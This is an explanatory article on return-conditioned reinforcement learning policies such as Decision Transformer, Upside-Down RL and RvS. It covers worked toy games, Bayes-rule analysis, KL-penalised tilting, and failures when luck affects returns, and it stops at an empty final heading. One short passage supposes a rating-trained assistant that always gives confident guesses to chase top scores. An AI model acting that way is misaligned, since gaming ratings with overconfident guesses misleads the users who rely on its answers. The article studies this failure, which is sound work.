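# Return-conditioned policies and the problem of asking for outcomes

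## Policies that take a desired return as input

A return-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions that takes a desired total reward as one of its inputs. To build one, researchers label each action in recordings of past behaviour with the total reward that followed it, then fit a model that predicts the action from the situation and the label. To run the policy, a user enters the total they want, and the model predicts the next action. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward, but the fitting is ordinary supervised learning, the same method used to train programs to name objects in photographs. The idea took its present form in 2019 and became popular after 2021, when a version called Decision Transformer did well on standard tests.

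### A game with eight recordings

A small game is enough to define the terms. A player has three turns in a field, and on each turn either gathers berries, which earns 1 point, or digs. The first dig loses 1 point, the second uncovers a chest worth 5 points, and a third finds nothing and loses 1 point. The game involves no chance.

The *state* is what the player needs to know to choose a move, which here is the turn number and the depth of the hole. Gathering and digging are the *actions*, the points are *rewards*, and one run through the three turns is an *episode*. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its *return*. A *policy* is any rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each state. "Always gather" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. There are eight ways to play. Suppose someone has recorded each of them once.

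| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gather | gather | gather | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| gather | gather | dig | 1, 1, −1 | 1 |
| gather | dig | gather | 1, −1, 1 | 1 |
| dig | gather | gather | −1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| gather | dig | dig | 1, −1, 5 | 5 |
| dig | gather | dig | −1, 1, 5 | 5 |
| dig | dig | gather | −1, 5, 1 | 5 |
| dig | dig | dig | −1, 5, −1 | 3 |

Most reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in the game and in the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal this way. The learner usually pursues this goal by playing repeatedly and observing the results. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot play new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*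 (Rawat, 2026) compares this to the position of economists, who mostly work with data they had no say in producing. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recordings, whether people, programs or a mixture. The eight episodes above could have come from a player who tossed a fair coin on every turn.

### The two proposals of 2019

The standard tool of reinforcement learning is a value function, which predicts the return from a state and an action. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the return an input, along with a time limit, and the action the output. The return and time limit work as a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time."

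Training examples for such a model are easy to obtain, because any stretch of past behaviour is a correct example of how to earn the return it earned in the time it took. Schmidhuber estimated that a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples, one for each pair of a starting step and a later one.

In a game as small as the one above, the policy can be found by counting, without any learning. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) starts from this counting rule. It considers all recorded stretches that begin in the present state, last the required time and earn the required reward, and chooses each action as often as those stretches began with it. Three of the eight episodes earned 5 points, and two of those three began with digging. A player who must earn 5 in three turns therefore digs first with probability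 two thirds.

Larger games rarely contain an exact match, so Srivastava and colleagues replaced the count with a neural network trained to generalise between similar cases. Their method learned online, alternating between training on the best episodes so far and playing new ones with an ambitious *request* (the return given to the policy as its target). Results against established algorithms were mixed. The method did better on a video game about dodging fireballs, did worse than one of two other algorithms on a simulated moon landing, and was slow to learn to balance a double pendulum. But when they varied the request after training on the moon landing, the average return followed it closely, with a correlation of about 0.98. A policy's *return matching* is how well the return it achieves tracks the return requested.

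Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently reached nearly the same method and gave a clear reason for it. Imitation normally needs expert examples, but a policy that takes the score as input can also learn from mediocre episodes, because every episode correctly demonstrates how to get the score it got. In the game, "dig, dig, dig" is a poor way to play, but it still shows the policy how to get 3.

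The paper tests two labels, the return and the advantage. The advantage is how much better things turned out after an action than one would expect on average from that state. The advantage label did better on every task in the main comparison, but neither label matched the best existing algorithms. In the offline test, where the training data came from a mediocre, half-trained policy, the return-labelled version performed about as well as plain imitation of that data. This suggests that asking for a higher return than usual did little to raise the return achieved.

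Both groups got poor or erratic results when they simply appended the request to the state, because a network can learn to predict actions fairly well from the state alone and make little use of the request. Both got better results from networks in which the request multiplies the internal signals, which makes the output depend more heavily on the request.

### Decision Transformer, step by step

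*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as predicting the next item in a sequence. Transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT and other language models, are good at this. Using one here requires a way to write an episode as a sequence.

Chen and colleagues write each time step as three items: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The *return-to-go* is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T. They use it in place of the individual rewards because the action should depend on what is still to come, and a list of past rewards would leave that out. Take the episode "gather, dig, dig", with rewards 1, −1 and 5. Its returns-to-go are 5, 4 and 5, so the string reads:

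5, (turn 1, no hole), gather, 4, (turn 2, no hole), dig, 5, (turn 3, hole one deep), dig.

The network receives three items for each of the last K steps, or 3K items in total. Each kind of item has its own linear layer, and all the layers produce vectors of the same size. The model adds to each vector a learned vector that marks the time step. A mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions.

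During training, the network predicts the action a_t at the position of the state s_t, using that state, the current return-to-go R_t, and everything earlier in the sequence. For discrete actions, the loss is the cross-entropy, −log π(a_t | R_1, s_1, a_1, …, R_t, s_t), where π is the probability the network gives to the recorded action. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, it is the squared error. Training minimizes the average loss over the steps. Rewards affect training only through the return-to-go labels, so an action from a terrible episode counts as much in the loss as one from the best. Chen and colleagues also trained the network to predict states and returns-to-go, but found no gain.

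At run time there is no recorded future to compute a return-to-go from, so the user supplies one. The loop goes like this:

1. The user sets a request, and the program enters it as the first return-to-go, followed by the starting state.
2. The network predicts an action, and the program carries it out.
3. The game returns a reward and a new state.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, appends the result and the new state to the string, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

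Suppose a network has fitted the eight recordings exactly, and the user asks for a return of 5. On the first turn, the network digs with probability two thirds and gathers with probability one third. Say it gathers.

| Turn | Return-to-go entered | State | Action | Reward | Still to earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no hole | gather | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 2 | 4 | no hole | dig | −1 | 4 − (−1) = 5 |
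| 3 | 5 | hole one deep | dig | 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

Only one recorded episode had no hole at turn 2 and earned 4 points from then on, and in that episode the player dug. Digging subtracts a point, so the target goes back up to 5. On turn 3, the matching recordings again contain only one action.

Suppose the requested return is 3. Two recorded episodes earned 3, "gather, gather, gather" and "dig, dig, dig", so the policy is equally likely to gather or dig first. If it digs, the return-to-go rises to 4. The second dig finds the chest, and the return-to-go drops to −1. The policy then digs in the empty hole and loses a point. A policy that maximized return would gather berries on that last turn and finish with 5. This one digs because it is imitating the "dig, dig, dig" episode.

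### Imitation, selective imitation and value estimates

Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, uses the same supervised learning without the return label. In the game, it reproduces the coin-tosser and averages 3 points. It can only be as good as the mixture of players in the data.

An imitator can also discard the weak episodes before cloning. If it keeps only the three that earned 5, it always earns 5, and it chooses actions with the same probabilities as the return-conditioned policy given a request for 5. This raises the question of whether the return label does anything that a filter would not. Chen and colleagues tested this by cloning only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data, ranked by episode return. On simulated robot tasks with plentiful data, the 10% version averaged 56.7 and Decision Transformer 56.1, on a scale where 100 is an expert. On the Atari game *Breakout*, with just 1%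 of a large archive to learn from, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and the 10% imitator 28.5, where 100 is a professional player. Discarding nine tenths of the data hurts when data are scarce, and the weaker episodes evidently contain a lot of information about how the game works. Someone also has to choose the percentage to keep, which Chen and colleagues could do only by testing the resulting policies. A policy cloned from only the best episodes cannot respond to a request for a lower return, such as 3.

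Value-based methods instead estimate what each action is worth in each state and prefer the action with the highest estimate, without taking a desired return as input. In the game, we can calculate these values backwards from the last turn. On that turn, with the hole one deep, digging is worth 5 and gathering is worth 1. So on the second turn, with no hole yet, digging is worth −1 + 5 = 4, while gathering is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Basing each estimate on later estimates is called bootstrapping.

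This has a well-known weakness offline, because the estimates for actions that the data barely cover may be far too high, and picking the highest estimate favours those errors. Conservative Q-learning, the main rival in the 2021 comparisons, counters this by lowering the estimates for actions that its own policy favours, relative to the estimates for actions in the data. Decision Transformer has no such correction, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that it needs none because it never optimises against a learned estimate.

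Decision Transformer can improve on its training data. In one demonstration, the model learned only from random walks through a small network of points, with a reward of −1 for every step before reaching the goal. When given the highest return it predicted was possible from each point as its target, it produced shortest paths.

### RvS, and the scores of 2021

*RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning; Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested how much of this was due to the transformer by replacing it with a plain network of two hidden layers, each 1,024 units wide. The network receives only the current state and the request, not earlier steps. *RvS* also changed the label from the total reward still to come to the average reward per remaining step, counting steps after an early end as zero. For "gather, dig, dig" the labels would be 5/3, 4/2 and 5/1. (A second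 version takes a goal, such as a place in a maze, instead of a reward.) Unlike the 2019 groups, Emmons and colleagues got good results by simply appending the request to the state, provided they chose the network's size and regularisation carefully.

The original scores for Decision Transformer had looked like a clear win. Over nine tasks with simulated running and hopping bodies, from a benchmark called D4RL, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 74.7, against 63.9 for conservative Q-learning. But they had copied the rival's scores from its own paper, which used an older and faulty version of the data. Emmons and colleagues ran it again on the corrected version. Averaged over the same nine tasks, the scores they list come out like this:

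| Method | Average score (expert = 100) |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 51.9 |
| RvS, with a requested reward | 71.7 |
| Imitation of the top 10% of episodes | 74.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning, run again | 80.6 |

On these tasks, careful imitation of the best tenth of the episodes did about as well as either return-conditioned policy. The evidence for Decision Transformer was stronger on tasks where rewards come late. Chen and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which the player must pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. After training on 10,000 random episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13.3%, though imitating only the successful episodes reached 95.1%.

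These numbers are now dated, but the method is still in use. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists several successors that condition on future states, demonstrations or a learned description of the task, and concludes that the choice of conditioning information is central to how well such policies generalise. Sources differ on what return to request. Murphy gives the highest return in the training data as an example of a suitable request, whereas *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes starting above the theoretical maximum as general practice.

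### Asking for a result

Someone might want to direct an AI system this way because they can request a result without knowing how to achieve it. One trained model also covers a whole range of requests, including requests for moderate returns, which a system built to maximise return cannot take. Chen and colleagues compare the requested return to a prompt that selects how expert the behaviour should be. The same approach could easily extend to a language model. A company could label each recorded conversation of its assistant with the customer's rating, train a model on all of them, and then ask for a nine out of ten.

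The network uses the desired return as one more input for predicting an action, not as a command. Emmons and colleagues had to tune this input by hand for every task. In one of their experiments, the data came from two walking policies, one mediocre and one expert, and the trained network could reproduce either but nothing in between. Requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, while requesting 110 produced about 105. Nobody could have predicted these results from the requested returns alone.

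## What conditioning on a return does to behaviour

In the berry game, a request for 5 made the policy dig first two thirds of the time, because two of the three episodes that earned 5 began with digging. The same counting works in any game, and Bayes' rule turns it into a formula. Take the behaviour policy, β, in some state s. The chance that it takes action a and then earns g from there on is β(a | s) · P(g | s, a). The same chance is also P(g | s) · P(a | s, g), which is the chance of earning g, times the chance of a among the cases that earned g. Setting the two equal and dividing by P(g | s) gives

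P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training would produce exactly these probabilities, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The factors are:

- β(a | s), how often the behaviour policy takes action a in state s.
- P(g | s, a), how often a return of g follows that action, with the behaviour policy also making every later choice.
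- P(g | s), how often a return of g follows from s, whatever the action. It is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. In the starting state it is the coverage, α.

On the first turn of the berry game, the coin-tosser digs with probability 1/2, earns 5 in half of the episodes that begin with digging, and earns 5 in 3/8 of all episodes. So the formula gives 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 3/8 = 2/3, as before.

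The policy reweights the actions in the recorded behaviour by how often the requested return followed each one. An action that the behaviour policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. If no episode from this state earned g, the formula divides by zero and is undefined. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) note this gap in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where their version of the formula uses probability densities because returns are continuous. A trained network will still output an action in such a case, but Bayes' rule does not determine which one.

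### A rare action that often works

In a game with one decision, the recorded players chose A 900 times and B 100 times. A returns 10 with probability 0.01, B returns 10 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise return 0. About 9 of the A plays and 50 of the B plays should therefore have returned 10. A policy asked for 10 imitates those 59 plays, so it picks B with probability 50/59, or about 85%. The formula gives the same result, 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 0.059.

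A maximizer always picks B and gets 10 half the time. The return-conditioned policy gets 10 about 43% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the original players. It still picks A 15% of the time because the players favoured A.

A stronger preference for A among the players can outweigh B's higher chance of returning 10. If the players had chosen B only once in every 1,000 plays, most of the recorded returns of 10 would have come from A. The policy, conditioned on a return of 10, would then pick B about 5% of the time, even though B is fifty times as likely as A to return 10.

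### Imitating successes and pursuing success

When asked for a return R, a return-conditioned policy imitates the behaviour in past episodes that got R, whereas a policy that pursues R chooses whatever actions make R most likely. Marks (2022) made this distinction in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, in a dispute with the writer Gwern about how such systems would behave.

The two can favour different actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next. Any other sequence loses. The recorded players chose at random.

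Among those players, the ones who started with a diamond won a quarter of the time, because they had to pick two more diamonds by luck, while those who started with a heart won half the time. So two thirds of the recorded wins began with a heart, and a policy conditioned on a win starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

But this policy plays differently from the recorded players. When it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every recorded win that began with a diamond continued that way. It would therefore win every game it started with a diamond, but it usually starts with a heart and wins two thirds of its games overall. A policy that maximised its chance of winning would always start with a diamond.

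The mismatch comes from the factor P(g | s, a), which assumes that the recorded players will make the later moves. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and they reproduced it with Decision Transformers trained on simple games. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not help, because the network's predictions about the recorded players are already correct. A value-based method avoids the problem because it values the first diamond on the assumption that the later ones will follow.

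Imitating successful actions can fall far short of maximizing success, even in a single decision. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an example with two slot-machine arms that pay off with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each half the time. Conditioning on a payoff gives a new policy that pulls the better arm with probability 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, just 1% of the possible gain, although enough data would reveal which arm is better.

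Russo also proves that the policy given by Bayes' rule never makes the requested result less likely than it was under the behaviour policy. With a single decision, the relative gain is exactly (σ/μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the success rate across the recorded actions. For A and B this is (0.147/0.059)², or about 6.2, so the success rate rises by about 620%, from 5.9% to 42.5%. For the two slot-machine arms it is 0.0001. Conditioning therefore helps most where the recorded players' choices made a big difference to the outcome. The guarantee covers only the chance of the requested result. In the berry game, requesting 1 makes 1 more likely but lowers the average return.

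The comparison is also with all the recorded behaviour pooled together. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) considers data from policies that were already pursuing different goals. Labelling the pooled data by outcome mixes actions taken for one goal with actions taken for another. In the paper's example, with one decision and two goals, the new policies scored about 13% worse on their goals than the policies that had produced the data.

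Repeating the process brings imitation closer to maximization. After one request for 10, the odds of B over A are 50 to 9. If that policy plays new games and a second policy imitates its successes, the odds become 2,500 to 9, a 99.6% share for B. The two slot-machine arms are so similar that the better one would need about 230 rounds to reach a 99% share. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of problems, repeated conditioning on success approaches the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took.

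### Exact, threshold and tilted requests

So far, the request has been for one particular return. Marks lists two alternatives, a cut-off and a bias towards higher returns. All three methods multiply the old probability of each episode by a weight that depends on its return R, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

- An *exact request* for g gives weight 1 to episodes with R = g and weight 0 to all others.
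- A *threshold request* gives weight 1 to every episode with R ≥ g and weight 0 to the rest.
- A *tilt* gives every episode the weight exp(κR), where the number κ sets how strongly it favours high returns.

Suppose a worker picks one of three jobs each day, and the jobs always pay 5, 8 and 10. In the records, the worker chose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence from the recorded distribution. For a new distribution p and an old one q, this is the sum of p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are the same, and grows as p puts more probability on outcomes that were rare under q.

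| Request | Job paying 5 | Job paying 8 | Job paying 10 | Average pay | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6.4 | 0 |
| Exactly 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 1.20 |
| At least 8 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 8.5 | 0.92 |
| Tilt, κ = 0.25 | 38% | 40% | 22% | 7.3 | 0.12 |
| Tilt, κ = 0.75 | 8% | 37% | 55% | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Tilt, κ = 3 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 10.0 | 2.25 |

The policy never takes the job that pays 10 when it is asked for exactly 8. If it is asked for at least 8, it takes both of the better jobs, in the same three-to-one ratio as the worker did. When the threshold admits a fixed top fraction of the recorded behaviour, the policy is a quantilizer. The tilt doesn't rule out any job, but at high values of κ the policy keeps little of the worker's habits.

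Marks worries most about the tilt, because it can make very high-reward episodes likely even if they hardly ever occur in the data. Suppose that one day in a million, the worker took a strange job that paid 100. A request for at least 8 would select that job about once in 400,000 tries, while a tilt with κ = 0.75 would select it practically every time.

### Why the tilt is a penalized maximizer

The tilt is also the solution to a familiar optimization problem. Assume for now that the actions fully determine the return. Write p₀(τ) for the probability of an episode τ under the behaviour policy, and p(τ) for its probability under a new policy. The problem is to choose p to maximize the expected return minus a penalty for departing from p₀:

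F(p) = E_p[R(τ)] − (1/κ) · KL(p ‖ p₀), with κ > 0.

The proof that the tilt solves it takes three steps.

1. Write the tilted distribution as p\*(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(κR(τ)) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(τ) = (1/κ) · [log p\*(τ) − log p₀(τ) + log Z].
2. Put this into F, and write the KL divergence as the average of log p(τ) − log p₀(τ) under p. The two log p₀ terms cancel, which leaves F(p) = (1/κ) · [log Z − KL(p ‖ p\*)].
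3. Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So F is highest when p = p\*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof for whole episodes. One consequence, shown in the table, is that the tilt with κ = 0.75 has a higher average pay and a lower KL than the request for at least 8. No policy could have a higher average pay than that tilt without a larger KL.

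The penalty has weight 1/κ, so κ determines where a tilted policy lies between imitating the data and maximizing the return. As κ approaches zero, the penalty outweighs the reward and the best policy imitates the data. As κ grows, the penalty matters less and the policy concentrates on the highest-return episodes that the behaviour policy could have produced.

The equivalence depends on the assumption about actions. If chance also affects the return, p\* makes lucky events more likely as well as good actions, but a policy controls only the actions. The equivalence is therefore exact for a language model writing text, where each chosen word is simply added to the text so far, but not for a game with dice.

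This penalty is most familiar from language models, which developers commonly fine-tune to score well on a learned measure of human preferences, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is closer to updating on evidence than to ordinary reward maximization. The original model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy is to always produce the highest-scoring text. The paper points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

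*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the size of the penalty as setting how far the model updates on the reward. The update is modest when the penalty is strong, and a weak penalty makes the reward count as almost certain evidence. The paper also cautions that explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

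### Multi-Game Decision Transformer

A tilt also removes the need to choose a number to request. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) needed this because it trained a single network to play 41 Atari games, and a good return in one game may be impossible in another. Its data came from the training runs of other game-playing programs and ranged from beginner to expert play.

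Lee and colleagues reversed the original order and put the screen image before the return, so that their network could learn to predict the return from what it saw. At each step, the program then does the following:

1. The network gives a probability for each whole-number return from −20 to 100. (The data count each reward as −1, 0 or 1, so these are not ordinary game scores.)
2. The program adds 10 × (R + 20)/120 to the log-probability of each return R.
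3. It draws a return at random from the adjusted distribution.
4. It uses that return as the request, draws an action from the network's predictions, and plays it.

Lee and colleagues write κ = 10 for this setting, but they apply it to the return as a fraction of the whole range. This is equivalent to a tilt of 1/12 per point of return, so each extra point raises the weight by about 9%. Across the whole range, the weight grows by a factor of about 22,000. If the network assigns a return of 100 a probability a million times lower than a return of 50, the return of 100 therefore remains less likely after weighting. As a result, the method requests returns that are high but likely. Drawing 128 returns from the network's predictions and requesting the highest worked about as well.

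To test the method against plain imitation, Lee and colleagues trained a second network of the same design without the return labels and ran both for 16 episodes of each game. By their count, the tilted policy did better in 31 of the 41 games. Its listed raw score is higher in 35, but some leads are tiny, such as 101.5 to 101.0 in *Amidar*. It scored 290.6 to the imitation network's 185.6 in *Breakout* and 5,173.8 to 1,175.6 in *Seaquest*, but did worse in *Carnival*, 2,213.8 to 2,986.9. Averaged over the middle half of the games, it reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the data. The main weakness of the test is that they trained each large network only once.

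They also tried imitating only the top 10% of episodes. In a comparison of smaller networks, this worked better than imitating every episode, but not as well as the tilted policy trained on all the data. This is stronger evidence for return labels than the 2021 robot tasks gave, because in those tasks imitating only the best episodes worked about as well as using return labels.

The method uses the same tilt for every game, which can lead it to request unrealistic returns. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that it could request returns of 60 to 100 in games where no recorded episode had come close. They kept the trained network and changed only how the requested return is chosen. They replaced the exponential weight on each return with the fraction of recorded episodes at that return that came from the last tenth of the recorded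 player's training, when it played best. They also adjusted the network's predicted distribution of returns towards the frequencies in the data. Over 39 games, the aggregate score rose from 1.35 to 1.73, where 1 is a human player's score. Scores improved by more than 10% in fourteen games and declined by more than 10% in four.

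## Returns that depend on luck

When chance affects the outcome, a high return is evidence of both good play and good luck. A return-conditioned policy imitates the actions in the successful episodes but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck". It can therefore fall far short of the requested return, even with unlimited data in which many episodes achieved it.

### A bet or a sure thing

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with a game that has one decision and three actions. The safe action always pays 1. The smaller bet pays 1 half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. The larger bet averages −5 and never pays exactly 1. The recorded player chose each action a third of the time, so 600 plays would look roughly like this:

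| Action | Plays | Plays that returned 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Smaller bet | 200 | 100 | −2.5 |
| Larger bet | 200 | 0 | −5 |

A policy asked for a return of 1 imitates the 300 plays that returned 1. A third of those were bets, so the policy bets a third of the time. Its average return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17, whereas never betting would return 1 every time.

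The policy gets the requested return in five plays out of six, while the recorded player got it in three. This agrees with Russo's proof that conditioning never makes the requested result less likely. But the policy loses 6 on the sixth play. It imitates only the plays labeled with the requested return, and the smaller bet won in all of those. The 100 plays in which the same bet lost have a different label, so the policy doesn't imitate them.

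More data would not help. Out of six million plays, three million would return 1 and one million of those would be bets, so the policy would still bet a third of the time. Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 recorded steps of this game, and the highest average return from any request they tried was −0.02. Conservative Q-learning, a value-based method, scored 1. Paster and colleagues point out that the problem had not shown up on the usual benchmarks because their simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or close to it.

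### How much chance the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the achieved return can fall below the request. Their theorem is about episodes of H steps, with each reward between 0 and 1, and it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Write f(s) for the return-to-go that the user or program enters in state s. The theorem has three conditions:

1. *Coverage.* From every starting state, the behaviour policy obtains the requested return with probability at least α.
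2. *Near determinism.* Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state. Anything else happens with probability at most ε.
3. *Consistent requests.* The request goes down by each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next state. Decision Transformer's subtraction step ensures this.

Under these conditions,

average request − average return achieved ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

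The main term comes from a rough argument. The chance of at least one surprise in an episode is at most εH. If only a fraction α of the episodes achieved the requested return, surprises could account for up to a fraction εH/α of those successes. A policy that relies on a surprise that doesn't happen can lose up to H, and multiplying this loss by that fraction gives εH²/α.

Even in an almost deterministic environment, the bound can be uninformative if few recorded episodes achieved the requested return. With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.4, out of a possible return of 10, if half the recorded episodes achieved the request. If one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the whole range of returns and so guarantees nothing. When ε = 0, so that only the starting state can be random, a policy asked for the best achievable return obtains it, provided some recorded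 episodes did.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study policies that repeatedly play new episodes and retrain on them, in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. For small games with exact probabilities, they prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal if the game is close enough to deterministic. Among games further from deterministic, they found some in which a tiny change in the probabilities makes the policy's success rate jump.

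### Three games with a one-in-a-hundred surprise

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step games to show that the bound can't be improved by much. With ε = 0.01 they are:

| Game | Action | Share of recorded plays | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice | the only action | 100% | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| Long shot | sure thing | 50% | always 0.99 |
| | long shot | 50% | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
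| Rare good action | good action | 1% | 1 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 |
| | bad action | 99% | 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |

In the first game, a policy asked for a return of 1 averages 0.01. The shortfall is 0.99, which is within the bound of 1.02. No policy could have averaged more, so the shortfall arises only because a return of 1 was the wrong thing to expect.

In the long-shot game, the sure thing always returned 0.99, so every recorded return of 1 came from the long shot. A policy asked for 1 therefore always takes the long shot, giving up a sure 0.99 for an expected 0.01. The user could have avoided this by asking for 0.99, which only the sure thing returned.

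In the third game, no requested return makes the policy choose the good action reliably. In 10,000 recorded plays, the players took the good action about 100 times, and 99 of those plays returned 1. They took the bad action 9,900 times, and 99 of those plays also returned 1. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5, although the good action averages 0.99. The only other return in the data is 0, and a policy asked for 0 takes the bad action almost every time.

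### Optimism bias

A policy asked for a very high return favours actions with variable results, since those actions produce most of the extreme outcomes. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, call this optimism bias. In their example, one action returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and the other returns 6 or 4. A policy asked for the highest recorded return, 10, always picks the first action and averages 0, although the second averages 5.

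They also tested it on a simple simulated driving task. One car follows another for up to ten seconds, earning reward for distance, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment in half the trials and speeds away in the rest, and the car behind cannot know which will happen. The training data came from automatic drivers that ranged from cautious to reckless.

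| Driver | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best recorded driver's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, request tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain imitation | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

When asked for the highest recorded return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the car in front braked. The recorded drivers had earned that return by driving fast behind a car that happened to speed away. Lower requests were safe but made the policy drive too slowly when the road was clear. Villaflor and colleagues describe the best value to request as quite arbitrary. They found it by trying several in the simulator, which someone with only the recordings could not have done.

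The assistant from the first section, which a company trains on customers' ratings, could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a confident guess is right 30% of the time, and gets a 10 when it is right and a 1 when it is wrong, while a careful answer always gets an 8. An assistant asked for a 10 would always guess, even though guesses average only 3.7.

Asking for a return above a threshold has the same problem if the threshold is too high. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot-machine arms that pay between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5 and mostly pay near 0 or near 1. These distributions imply that the reliable arm beats a threshold of 0.9 about 58% of the time, and a typical volatile arm about 20%. At a threshold of 0.99, the chances fall to 1.5% for the reliable arm and 6.4% for the volatile one. Raising the threshold therefore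 helps at first, because it separates the good arm from the rest, but raising it too far makes the policy worse than the random player who produced the data.

### Evidence about an action and effects of an action

A return-conditioned policy uses P(a | g), the probability that a player who earned g had taken action a. Choosing well requires knowing the reverse, how the return depends on the action. In the betting game, a player who earned a return of 1 took the safe action with probability two thirds, but that probability does not reflect how much the bets lose when they fail.

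Two theories of choice from philosophy look relevant here. *Evidential decision theory* ranks each action a by the average outcome given that the agent takes it. *Causal decision theory* ranks each action by the average outcome if someone set it from outside, leaving its usual causes unchanged. Statisticians write the probabilities used in the first average as P(outcome | a) and those used in the second as P(outcome | do(a)).

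A return-conditioned policy goes wrong in the betting game because it conditions on the outcome and infers the action from it. Evidential decision theory also relies on conditioning, but both it and causal decision theory recommend the safe action, because they compare the actions' average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5.

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree when something else affects both the action and the outcome. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) analyses with a causal diagram. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. A simple evidential calculation treats this correlation as a reason not to smoke, but a causal calculation does not, because quitting would not remove the lesion.

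The difference also affects what data an agent needs. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that evidential decision theory needs only observations of what people did and what happened, whereas causal decision theory needs to know what happens under interventions. An offline reinforcement learning agent has only observations. These are enough for causal decision theory too if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the players' choices and the results, because the observational and interventional probabilities are then equal.

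*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines two versions of evidential decision theory for decisions over several steps, one that conditions on the next action and one that conditions on the agent's whole future policy. The two corresponding causal versions are the same, because setting an action from outside gives no evidence about anything else.

### Demonstrators who knew something the policy cannot see

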